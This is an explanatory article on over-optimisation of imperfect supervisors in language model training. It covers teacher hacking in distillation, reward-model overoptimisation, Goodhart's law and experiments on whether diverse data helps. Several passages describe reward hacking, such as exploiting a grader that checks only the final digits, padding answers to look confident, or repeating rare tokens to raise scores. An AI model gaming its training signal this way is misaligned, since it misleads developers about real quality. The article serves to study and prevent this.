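# Data diversity as a defence against over-optimising an imperfect supervisor in language model training

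## Imperfect supervisors, over-optimisation and the meanings of data diversity

Over-optimisation is training a model past the point where a better score from its training signal still means better performance on the task its developers care about. This is a risk because the signal is almost never the task itself. Developers of language models want truthful answers, useful summaries and working code, but the signals they can compute millions of times are agreement with a larger model, a score from a second neural network, a label from a cheap annotator or a pass from a test program. A supervisor is any source of such a signal. Broader training data is one candidate defence, and it is appealing in practice because a developer can gather more data without first finding out what is wrong with the supervisor. Whether it works depends a good deal on what "broader" means and which data the developer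 broadens.

### Four kinds of supervisor

In distillation, a large model, the teacher, supervises a smaller one, the student, by giving it examples to imitate. Developers use distillation to get similar performance at a fraction of the running cost. The idea goes back to papers from 2006 and 2015 on compressing large models, and developers have since used it for Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-V3, among others. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) observes that most work on distillation treats replicating the teacher as the final goal, although the teacher only approximates the true distribution, meaning the text that a developer would ideally want. One possible result, which the paper calls teacher hacking, is that the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the true distribution.

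A reward model is a network that gives responses numerical scores. Annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns scores that predict their choices. In the usual statistical model, set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the probability that annotators prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the comparisons don't establish an absolute level of quality. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with a high r. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common variant, an AI judge replaces the annotators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,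 2026) points out that the reward model then inherits the judge's blind spots.

A weak labeller is a person or a smaller model whose labels are used to train a more capable model. In distillation, by contrast, the supervisor is usually the stronger model. If a weak labeller repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, the model being trained can learn the mistake along with the task.

Automatic graders mark finished answers. Some are programs, such as unit tests for code or checkers for the final line of a mathematics problem; others are language models with a marking scheme. Wang and colleagues argue that programs, though they look like the safest supervisors, make only narrow checks: a grader that checks only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same mark. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a deliberately flawed grader of this sort (RLVR is reinforcement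 learning with verifiable rewards). A table of rules turns each of six digits into a pair of digits, and the right answer is the resulting string of twelve. The grader compares only the last pair, so a model can earn full marks by learning a sixth of the task. Since every digit is a 1 or a 2, 1,024 of the 4,096 possible strings pass, though only one is correct.

### Goodhart's law

The general observation behind this comes from economics. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern in past statistics is liable to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

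Goodhart's law does not specify a mechanism, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) described four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart, the mildest, arises whenever the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team picks its players on height alone. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyse the simplest case, in which the supervisor's score equals the true score plus independent noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real on average. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the supervisor's score but never falls. In their experiments it did fall, and they conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or another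 mechanism was involved.

Noise of another kind can be enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) still treats the measure as the sum of goal and error but changes their distributions. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal correlate negatively among the highest values of the measure, and the best scores come mostly from large errors. In that case, a supervisor's average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable it will be under heavy optimisation.

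Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which measure and goal went together. Wang and colleagues describe the version that affects language models. Strong optimisation moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the supervisor's own training data, and there the score comes to depend on superficial correlates of quality. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives examples: long, confident-sounding responses that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens whose repetition happens to raise the reward. The property at stake is coverage, meaning how well the training data represents the outputs that the optimised model will produce. (In causal Goodhart, measure and goal correlate although raising the measure does nothing for the goal; in adversarial Goodhart, some other agent has a reason to game the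 measure.)

Detecting any of these effects requires two scores. The proxy metric records how well the trained model satisfies its supervisor on prompts not used in training. The gold metric records how well the model matches the true target. Nobody can compute a gold metric for most real tasks, and a developer who could would train on it. Experimenters therefore build a target. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model in place of human annotators, and Tiapkin and colleagues treat one language model, which they call the oracle, as the ground truth. A less artificial option is to compare the supervisor with a better one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training grader with the unanimous verdict of three frontier models from different developers. This exposes the weaker grader's mistakes but cannot reveal an error on which all three judges agree.

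### Distillation and KL divergence

The two scores are easiest to follow by hand in distillation. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In hard distillation, the student receives only the tokens that the teacher generated. In soft distillation, it receives all of the teacher's probabilities at each step, which are far more informative, and training reduces the distance between them and the student's own.

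The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)].

The divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical, and its value depends on their order because it is an average weighted by P. Forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), averages over what the teacher would write. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, it penalises a student for giving low probability to any token that the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), averages over what the student would write. It penalises output that is improbable under the teacher but ignores good answers that the student never produces, so a student can do well by concentrating on one of the teacher's likely answers and dropping the rest.

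The comparison also requires text, which can come from offline or online data. Offline data is a fixed set of prompts and responses that training reuses in every pass, or epoch. Online data consists of new responses that the teacher or the student generates for each batch of prompts. When the student generates the responses and the teacher scores them, the method is called on-policy distillation. Prompts may repeat in either case, because online sampling renews only the responses.

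Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, each with probability 0.5 under the true distribution. An imperfect teacher gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. The student starts with 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and training moves it steadily towards the teacher. At the start, the forward KL from teacher to student is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.583.

| Student's split between A and B | Proxy: KL from teacher to student | Gold: KL from truth to student |
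|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 0.583 | 0.223 |
| 50/50 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0 | 0.087 |

Both columns are distances, so lower is better. The proxy falls throughout. The gold metric falls to zero when the student matches the truth and then rises again, giving a U-shaped curve. A developer who saw only the proxy column would have no reason to stop at the middle row. Reverse KL shows the same pattern, with values of 0.534, 0.087 and 0 for the proxy and 0.193, 0 and 0.082 for the gold metric.

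The teacher in this example is closer to the truth than the student is at the start, at a distance of 0.087 against 0.223, and the student ends up better than it began. Tiapkin and colleagues mention, as the simple case of teacher hacking, a student that starts out closer to the truth than its teacher, and they add that in realistic applications the teacher is the better model. The U can evidently appear there too, but whether it does depends on the student's route to the teacher. A student that began at 90/10 would approach the truth all the way to 70/30, its gold distance falling from 0.511 to 0.087 without any upturn.

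### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Overfitting and over-optimisation both leave the model worse at the real task, but they affect the held-out proxy score differently. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so its training loss keeps falling while the supervisor's score on held-out prompts gets worse. Under over-optimisation, the held-out proxy score improves or holds steady while the gold metric gets worse. Lambert attributes the difference to the metric. An overfitted model fails to generalise to new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model does generalise, but to an objective that was never quite right. A validation set scored by the same supervisor therefore detects overfitting but not over-optimisation.

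Papers use these terms differently. *On Goodhart's law* counts overfitting as an instance of the law, in which training-set performance is the measure that became a target. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use "overoptimization" only when raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, which excludes cases where the true reward merely stops improving.

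In real training runs, it can be hard to tell ordinary overfitting from over-optimisation of the supervisor. Tiapkin and colleagues distilled two teachers of different sizes into the same student, a T5 model with 77 million parameters, on a fixed set of news summaries. With the 800-million-parameter teacher, the student's held-out distance from the teacher rose slightly, which they class as ordinary overfitting. With the 250-million-parameter teacher, that distance levelled off while the distance from the oracle grew, which they class as teacher hacking. The diagnosis therefore depends on whether the held-out distance from the teacher rises slightly or stays flat. The distinction matters because more data is the standard remedy for overfitting. An experimenter who credits diverse data with preventing over-optimisation has to show that the held-out proxy measure did not get worse without it.

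### Four senses of diversity

"Diverse data" can refer to several properties, and a dataset can have one without the others. Prompt diversity depends on how many prompts there are and how much they differ, so a large set is not necessarily diverse. Tiapkin and colleagues used 450,000 prompts for English-to-German translation, but they suspect the set had little diversity to begin with because it contains only relatively short sentences.

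Response diversity is the number of responses to a single prompt and how much they differ. When the total number of responses is fixed, collecting more per prompt reduces prompt diversity. For example, a developer limited to 200,000 teacher responses may collect one for each of 200,000 news articles or five for each of 40,000. Five summaries of one article will resemble one another more than summaries of five different articles.

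How fresh the responses are depends on the training schedule. Over 50 epochs, offline training uses the same 200,000 responses 50 times, while online sampling for the same prompts draws ten million responses, or 50 per prompt instead of one. A simple comparison of offline and online data therefore changes both the amount of repetition and the number of responses per prompt.

The range of tasks is a separate kind of diversity. A million distinct articles, each with the instruction to summarise it, exercise only one skill, while a much smaller set of instructions may cover translation, arithmetic and advice.

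All four are properties of the data, which can be diverse even when the trained model's output is not. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a case where 80 per cent of people prefer one response and 20 per cent another, and the preference data records this faithfully. With a typical setting of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the best policy under RLHF produces the majority's choice 99.9999 per cent of the time. In distillation, the choice of loss also affects the diversity of the output. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL raised the entropy of the student's output (how widely it spreads its probability) and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher tried and whether or not the student wrote its own training text. Who wrote the text made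 two to three times less difference than the choice of loss.

### Two places where breadth can enter

Developers can broaden the supervisor's training data, or they can keep the supervisor fixed and broaden the data on which the model trains against it. In the two-answer example, better data for the supervisor might move its split from 70/30 towards 50/50, but extra prompts and responses for the model leave the supervisor at 70/30.

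Gao and colleagues varied the supervisor's data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Making four passes over the same comparisons had no effect, but a single pass over four times as many helped substantially. The language models trained against these reward models wrote new responses throughout and still over-optimised, so fresh responses were not a sufficient defence in that setting.

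Aouad and colleagues use M for the number of comparisons that train the reward model and K for the KL divergence allowed between the language model and its starting point, a measure of optimisation pressure. Their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 prompts on code, mathematics and other topics, with 600 responses to each. It therefore covers varied subjects and has very many responses per prompt, but a modest number of prompts.

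In their summarisation experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues trained the teacher on oracle responses to 25,000 prompts, then trained the student against it on 200,000 prompts from the same distribution. They varied only the diversity of the student's data, so any errors the teacher had learned stayed the same.

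## What theory says broader data can and cannot correct

A student can do badly on the real task because it imitates its supervisor poorly or because the supervisor is wrong. Broader data helps the student imitate the supervisor, since it shows how the supervisor behaves on more kinds of input. It does not directly correct the supervisor's mistakes, because the same supervisor labels every extra example.

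For numerical answers, the split can be exact. Let t₀ be the true answer, t the teacher's and s the student's, and measure each error as half the mean squared difference. An identity that Hara and Hino (2026) prove in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* then gives

true error = teacher's error + imitation error + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)],

where E is an average over inputs. The last term is negative when the student's departures from the teacher happen to offset the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the true answer is 10, the teacher's answer is 12, and training moves the student from 6 up to 12. The student's true error is 8 at the start, 0 as it passes 10 and 2 at the end, which is the same U-shape as in the two-answer example with the 50/50 truth. At 10, the teacher's error and the imitation error are both 2 and the last term is −4. At 12, only the teacher's error remains. A student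 that imitates perfectly always ends with exactly its teacher's error, however much data it took to get there.

### A factor the teacher cannot represent

Hara and Hino apply this to a teacher with a structural blind spot. Their model has three small networks: a true teacher that defines the right answers, a teacher that labels the training data, and a student. Each network has one layer of hidden units. Each unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network's output is the sum of the units' outputs divided by the square root of the number of units.

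The inputs are long vectors of independent random numbers, and certain directions in the input space act as factors. The true teacher's units form two groups, one responding to a factor U₁ and the other to U₂, and each unit also has a component of its own. Every unit of the true teacher also responds to a third factor, U₃, with strength δ_miss. The teacher has the same design but lacks U₃, so δ_miss sets how much it misses.

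At each training step, the student receives a random input it has not seen before and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. When the input vectors are very long, the randomness of individual steps averages out, and a few differential equations describe the whole course of training. They track how well the student's units align with the teacher's, how strongly they respond and how much they resemble one another.

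The main theorem shows that neither these equations nor the error between student and teacher depends on δ_miss. It also shows that the true error strictly increases with δ_miss, and so does the gap between the true error and the imitation error (provided the student is not negatively aligned with the teacher). The first result holds because the student's updates depend only on t − s, and U₃ appears in neither t nor s. The inputs vary along U₃, so the student sees plenty of relevant variation, but the teacher's answers never respond to it and so give the student no signal to learn from.

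Hara and Hino also solved the equations for true teachers with 2 to 12 units and students with 1 to 8. At δ_miss = 0.15, the missing factor supplies only about 13 per cent of the variance of each unit's weighted sum, but the gap for the 12-unit true teacher was about 0.27. For comparison, the imitation error in the same grid reached about 0.34 for one-unit students and fell to about 0.09 for large ones. A modest omission produces a gap this large because all the units share it, so its effects add up instead of cancelling. For large true teachers, the gap grows with δ_miss at a rate proportional to the number of units. Making the student larger barely changed the gap, and Hara and Hino recommend improving the teacher instead.

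The student had an endless supply of new inputs from the whole distribution, which is the broadest set of prompts the setting allows. Narrow data therefore can't explain the error that remained.

The model has no fixed dataset, so it cannot compare narrow data with broad data. It also gives each input only one answer, so it cannot represent response diversity. Hara and Hino assume that the student never learns the teacher's unit-specific quirks, and they note that without this simplification a small gap could appear even at δ_miss = 0. Nor does the model show over-optimisation, which requires the true error to get worse. The theorem compares omissions of different strengths, not different moments in training. The largest part of the gap does not involve the student, so the true error falls roughly in step with the imitation error and levels off at a higher value.

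### Random and systematic mistakes

Some older models give a more favourable result, in which a student surpasses the only teacher it observes. In *Analysis of on-line learning* (Miyoshi and Okada, 2006), the true teacher, the teacher and the student all compute weighted sums of their inputs, with some noise in the output. The teacher is still learning from the true teacher, in steps so large that it keeps circling the right weights without settling on them. The student learns only from this moving teacher. With a learning rate of 1.2, the student was always worse than its teacher, but with a rate of 0.3 it overtook the teacher partway through training and stayed ahead. The threshold between these two outcomes was 0.58 in this example. As the rate approaches zero, the student's weights converge on the true ones, because small steps average over the positions the teacher passes through.

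That works because the teacher's mistakes point in different directions at different times, so the student can average them out. It can't do this with a single teacher whose weights are wrong and fixed. The companion paper, *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* (Miyoshi and Okada, 2006), makes the comparison possible because its student learns from several fixed teachers in turn. The paper measures how similar two sets of weights are by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If every teacher has a cosine of 0.7 with the true weights, there is no output noise, and the learning rate is very small, the paper's formulas give the following true errors for the student.

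| Number of teachers | Independent mistakes (cosine between teachers 0.49) | Partly shared mistakes (0.8) | Identical mistakes (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| Unlimited | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

Each teacher's own error is 0.300. A student trained by a single fixed teacher ends up with the same error, even with an unlimited stream of new inputs. Adding teachers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The remaining error of 0.045 arises because averaging gives the student weights that point in the right direction but are too small. These results require a learning rate below 1. Above that, more numerous and more varied teachers make the student worse.

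Diversity among supervisors is what helps here. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the related result that combining several reward models mitigates reward hacking. But if all the models learned from the same annotators, who shared the same prejudice, the right-hand column of the table would describe the case better.

A student can also lose its early advantage over its teacher when the two share a blind spot. Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, kept the moving teacher but chose a true teacher that neither the moving teacher nor the student could represent. The student was temporarily better than the moving teacher but ended at the same error. Hara and Hino place the same limit on averaging, which can remove noise, drift or scatter around the truth but cannot supply a factor that never enters the training signal.

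Language model distillation involves both kinds of mistake. A teacher's responses are sampled at random, so one response per prompt is a noisy record of what the teacher would write. Sampling more responses, or using more prompts, averages out that noise. The estimate then converges on the teacher's distribution, so if the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.5, ten million samples will produce a very precise estimate of 0.7.

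### Coverage and the density ratio

So far the supervisor's error has been a single number, an average over inputs. If coverage is poor, that average may be a poor measure of a reward model's errors on the responses that optimisation produces.

For a given prompt, the density ratio of a response is its probability under the optimised model divided by its probability in the data used to train the reward model. If a response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the data and 1 in 10 under the optimised model, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,000.

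Suppose the reward model overrates this response by 5 points and scores every other response correctly. Its average error on the data is 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005, which looks negligible. Under the optimised model, the average error is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, a thousand times larger. More generally, if no density ratio exceeds C, the average size of the error under the optimised model is at most C times its average on the data.

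Collecting twice as many responses from the same distribution may lower the reward model's average error, but the ratio remains 1,000. A sample of 2,000 responses also has an 82 per cent chance of not including the wrongly scored response. If the developer instead broadens its collection so that this response appears once in 1,000, the ratio falls to 100 and the reward model has ten times as many chances to learn the right score. A dataset can be diverse by any ordinary standard and still lack the responses that optimisation will favour.

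*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that coverage also matters for methods that leave a language model's weights unchanged and use a reward model to choose among its responses. The paper proves a lower bound on the worst-case shortfall from the best possible result. For any such method, some pair of true reward and reward model, with average error within the permitted limit, produces at least that shortfall. The paper measures coverage by the average density ratio under the ideal model instead of the maximum. In the example above, that average is about 101 if the optimised model is treated as the ideal one.

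### What fresh responses contribute

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses density ratios to compare two ways of training on the same preference data. In online RLHF, a reward model fitted to that data scores new responses, and training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drift, β × KL(model‖starting model). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor new responses. It trains the language model to make the preferred response in each stored pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

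The analysis assumes that people's choices follow a bounded true reward, that the stored responses come from the starting model, and that DPO and online RLHF both learn the reward with a small mean squared error ε over those responses. For both methods, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is then at most a constant times C√ε, where C is the largest density ratio. C must cover every possible model for DPO, but only models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model for online RLHF. If the reward model's scores never exceed R′ in absolute value, the penalty keeps the trained model's divergence below 2R′/β.

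A case with three responses shows why DPO needs so much more. The starting model produces the first two and never the third, so the stored data contains no information about the third. If DPO underrates both of the first two by a tenth of β, their probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the remaining 9.5 per cent goes to the third. The model still fits the data very well, but it now produces a response that the starting model never would, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. Online training would detect this, because KL(model‖starting model) is an average over the model's own responses.

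The authors tested the idea by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence from the starting model from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. Because the new responses had no labels, they cannot have added information about quality. They helped by keeping the model close to the region that the original data covered. This fits with Gao and colleagues' finding that over-optimisation occurred despite fresh responses.

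The bounds are weak numerical guarantees. A KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of the density ratio, so a value of 27 means that at least one response has a ratio of e^27 or more, which is over 500 billion. A small divergence doesn't ensure a small ratio either. The response that went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 has a ratio of 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.6 if the other responses keep their relative proportions. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they assume a reasonable C as well as a bounded divergence. Their theory also assumes that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, so it covers the breadth of responses but not how a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

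### Rare but enormous errors

The gap between KL divergence and density ratio is widest when a supervisor's errors are rare and very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty can control the error. The answer depends on whether the error's distribution is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

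"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose a scoring error greater than t has a probability of 1/t³ under the starting model. An optimised model could produce errors greater than 1,000 one per cent of the time, up from one time in a billion. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500 with this tail, so this would add about 15 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. The model could gain the same 15 points by producing errors greater than a million once in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003. Yet the density ratio, which measures how much more likely the optimised model is to produce these errors than the starting model, would be ten trillion instead of ten million. If the tail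 were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a model so close to its starting point can't be much better in reality, and its high score is nearly all error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Song and colleagues rule it out by assuming bounded scores. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward function would prevent it, but add that clipping the scores can create new errors where very large gains and losses are real, as in stock trading.

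When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, with a true reward between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to overrated middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot push the average true reward above 1.

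To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that using it one per cent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 for a gain of about 0.02 points. These results are reassuring about the two models tested, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. They also suggest that heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier cause is that errors and true reward are not independent.

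### Predictions for broader data

If an experiment keeps the supervisor fixed and adds new prompts, Hara and Hino's result predicts that the proxy metric will improve while the true error levels off at a floor set by the supervisor. More responses per prompt from the same teacher should help only until the sampling noise has averaged out. Miyoshi and Okada's ensemble model suggests that adding teachers should lower the floor if their mistakes differ.

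Song and colleagues' bounds predict that fresh responses, even unlabelled ones, will help by limiting drift. They also suggest spending any budget for new comparisons on responses like those the optimised model will write, because a given average error does the most damage there. Kwa and colleagues' theorems imply that a lower average error is not enough if a few enormous errors remain. Broader data for the language model would not correct those errors, and more sampling might make the model more likely to find one.

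None of these results predicts that varied prompts or responses will stop the true error from rising late in training, but the equation at the start of this section allows it. Because the teacher's error is constant, the remaining term must be increasing if the true error rises while the imitation error holds steady or falls. The student is then losing departures from the teacher that had offset the teacher's mistakes. Training on a small, repeated dataset could plausibly affect those departures differently from training on a broad one, even when the two students end up equally close to the teacher.

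## The oracle, teacher and student experiment

The most direct test of broader data comes from Tiapkin and colleagues. They built the true target themselves, so they could measure a student's distance from both its teacher and the true target throughout training. Students that trained for a long time on a fixed set of teacher responses eventually moved away from the true target, while students that trained on fresh responses did not. From this and several related tests, they conclude that data diversity is the key factor in preventing teacher hacking. The experiments support that conclusion less firmly than they support the contrast between fixed and fresh data, because the two kinds of data differ in several ways.

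### Definition and design

The paper defines teacher hacking as a property of a whole training run. Let sₖ be the student's distribution over responses after k steps, t the teacher's and ρ the true one. The run exhibits teacher hacking if, as k grows without limit,

dist(sₖ, t) decreases while dist(sₖ, ρ) increases.

The definition allows any distance measure for "dist", so a run might qualify under one measure but not another. The definition doesn't require the student to end up worse than it began, or worse than its teacher. It also describes endless training, whereas a real run can show only which way the two distances were moving when it stopped.

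The oracle is Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. The teachers and students are smaller T5 models with 77 million, 250 million or 800 million parameters. Most experiments pair an 800-million-parameter teacher with a 250-million-parameter student. The prompts come from three public datasets: XSum (news articles to summarise), WMT-14 (English sentences to translate into German) and Natural Instructions (more than 1,600 tasks with written instructions). Tiapkin and colleagues kept only the prompts from these datasets, because the oracle's responses serve as the ground truth.

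Training has two stages. In the first, the oracle writes responses to a modest number of prompts, and both the teacher and the student learn from them. In the second, the student learns only from the teacher, by soft distillation on a larger set of prompts.

| Dataset | Prompts with oracle responses | Distillation prompts | Longest prompt, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 25,000 | 200,000 | 1,024 |
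| WMT-14 | 50,000 | 450,000 | 80 |
| Natural Instructions | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2,048 |

The paper gives conflicting figures for XSum. The main text gives 25,000 oracle prompts and 50 epochs, but the appendix lists 100,000 oracle prompts and enough training steps for 62.5 passes over 200,000 prompts. All the students on that dataset presumably shared the same settings, so comparisons between them should still be valid. But the number of oracle prompts affects how good the teacher is likely to be, which matters for interpreting the results.

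Both metrics apply to whole responses to held-out prompts. For forward KL, the teacher writes the responses for the proxy metric, and the oracle writes them for the gold metric. The calculation adds up the divergence between that model's next-token probabilities and the student's at every position, so a distance of 18 is the total for an entire summary. The design follows Gao and colleagues' use of a large reward model as the truth, but it tracks progress by the student's distance from the teacher instead of its distance from the starting model.

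### Fixed and fresh responses

In the main experiment, the teacher wrote one summary for each of the 200,000 XSum articles, and the student trained on these summaries for 50 epochs. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose, as in the two-answer example.

Tiapkin and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the numbers below come from the axis labels, which appear to mark the lowest and highest points plotted. If they do, the U-shaped curve lies between about 18.8 and 19.8, and the late deterioration is at most about 5 per cent of the distance.

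Other students trained on a new summary each time an article came up, written either by the teacher or, in on-policy distillation, by the student itself. Both distances fell throughout training in both versions. The same contrast between fixed and fresh data appeared on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Lowest proxy, fixed data | Lowest proxy, fresh data | Lowest gold, fixed data | Lowest gold, fresh data |
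|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 8.94 | 7.08 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| WMT-14 | 5.18 | 4.24 | 22.6 | 21.7 |
| Natural Instructions | 1.90 | 1.54 | 4.86 | 4.57 |

Fresh responses lowered the best gold distance by 4 to 11 per cent and the best proxy distance by 18 to 21 per cent. Much of their effect was therefore to make the student imitate its teacher more closely. It hardly mattered whether the teacher or the student wrote the fresh responses. On XSum, the lowest gold distance was 16.8 with the teacher's text and about 17 with the student's.

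The pattern also held with other losses. On XSum, fixed data led to teacher hacking when training and measurement used reverse KL or a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each model with the average of the two.

The gold metric remained stable over one to three epochs of fixed data, and Tiapkin and colleagues recommend either fresh responses or a small number of epochs. Stopping early prevents the late deterioration, but fresh data did better on XSum, where its best gold distance was 16.8, compared with 18.8 for fixed data.

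A further experiment mixed the two sources by drawing each training batch from either the fixed set or the current student, with a set probability. When 10 per cent of batches were new student text, the gold metric levelled off instead of rising. With 50 per cent, the effect disappeared, and with 90 per cent the curves were nearly the same as with student text alone. Over 50 epochs of 200,000 examples, even 10 per cent amounts to about a million new responses, five times the size of the fixed set.

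### Trading prompts for responses

Generating fresh responses doesn't change the prompts, so these runs can't be used to measure the effect of prompt diversity. Tiapkin and colleagues tested that separately by fixing the total number of teacher responses and varying the number of prompts. On XSum, the student trained on one response to each of 200,000 articles, two responses to each of 100,000, or five to each of 40,000.

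The training loss and the proxy metric followed almost the same course in all three cases, but the gold metric was worse with half of the articles than with all of them, and worse again with a fifth. This is the paper's strongest evidence that diversity itself matters, because a general failure to imitate the teacher would also have worsened the proxy metric. The result also counts as over-optimisation rather than overfitting, since the narrower data did little or no harm to the held-out proxy score.

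Another test kept all the prompts and gave each one two or three responses. An epoch on XSum was still 200,000 examples, so students with more responses did not train for longer. Both the proxy and the gold metric improved, and the curves moved towards those of a student with fresh teacher responses. On WMT-14 and Natural Instructions, the extra responses again improved the gold metric but improved the proxy only marginally.

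Using fewer prompts also hurt the student's performance on Natural Instructions. If the reduced set was a random fifth of the prompts, it still contained 100,000 prompts, or about 60 for each of 1,600 tasks, so the range of tasks would have been nearly the same. The student probably did worse because it had fewer examples of each task.

On WMT-14, cutting the number of prompts to a half or a fifth had almost no effect. Tiapkin and colleagues suggested that the dataset's short sentences explain this, but they did so after seeing the result and did not measure the diversity of any dataset, so the explanation remains a guess. The number of prompts does not explain the exception, because a fifth of WMT-14 is 90,000 prompts, slightly fewer than the 100,000 that were too few on Natural Instructions.

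Adding extra responses helped most on WMT-14. A second translation of an old sentence may teach the student about as much as a translation of a new one. That would explain why replacing prompts with responses did very little harm there, and why adding responses helped a good deal. This explanation is compatible with the authors' guess that the sentences are much alike. It also means that their advice to prioritise new prompts when the number of responses is limited may not hold for every task.

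### Flat and rising proxy curves

The definition of teacher hacking requires the student to keep getting closer to the teacher. On XSum, with the 800-million-parameter teacher and 250-million-parameter student, the student did so under all three losses. The other cases are less clear. On WMT-14 and Natural Instructions, Tiapkin and colleagues describe the proxy distance under fixed data as decreasing or stagnating. In the two runs with the 77-million-parameter student, they counted a flat curve with the 250-million-parameter teacher as teacher hacking and a slight rise with the 800-million-parameter teacher as ordinary overfitting.

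The difference between these cases seems to be one of degree. Even in the clearest example of teacher hacking, the student on fixed data reached a low training loss faster than the student on fresh data but imitated the teacher less well on held-out prompts, which is a common sign of memorisation. The experiments also ran without dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by switching off random units at each training step. Dropout or a similar measure might have reduced the late rise without any new data, but the paper does not test this.

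The 77-million-parameter student was trained in two runs, one with a larger teacher and one with a smaller teacher. It stayed further from the larger teacher, with a lowest proxy distance of 11.9 against 9.86, but came closer to the oracle in that run, with a lowest gold distance of 21.7 against 22.7. Using the larger teacher therefore reduced the lowest gold distance by about 4 per cent, roughly the same improvement as fresh responses gave on WMT-14. This is consistent with Hara and Hino's advice to improve the teacher, though the larger model may also have been easier to learn from for other reasons.

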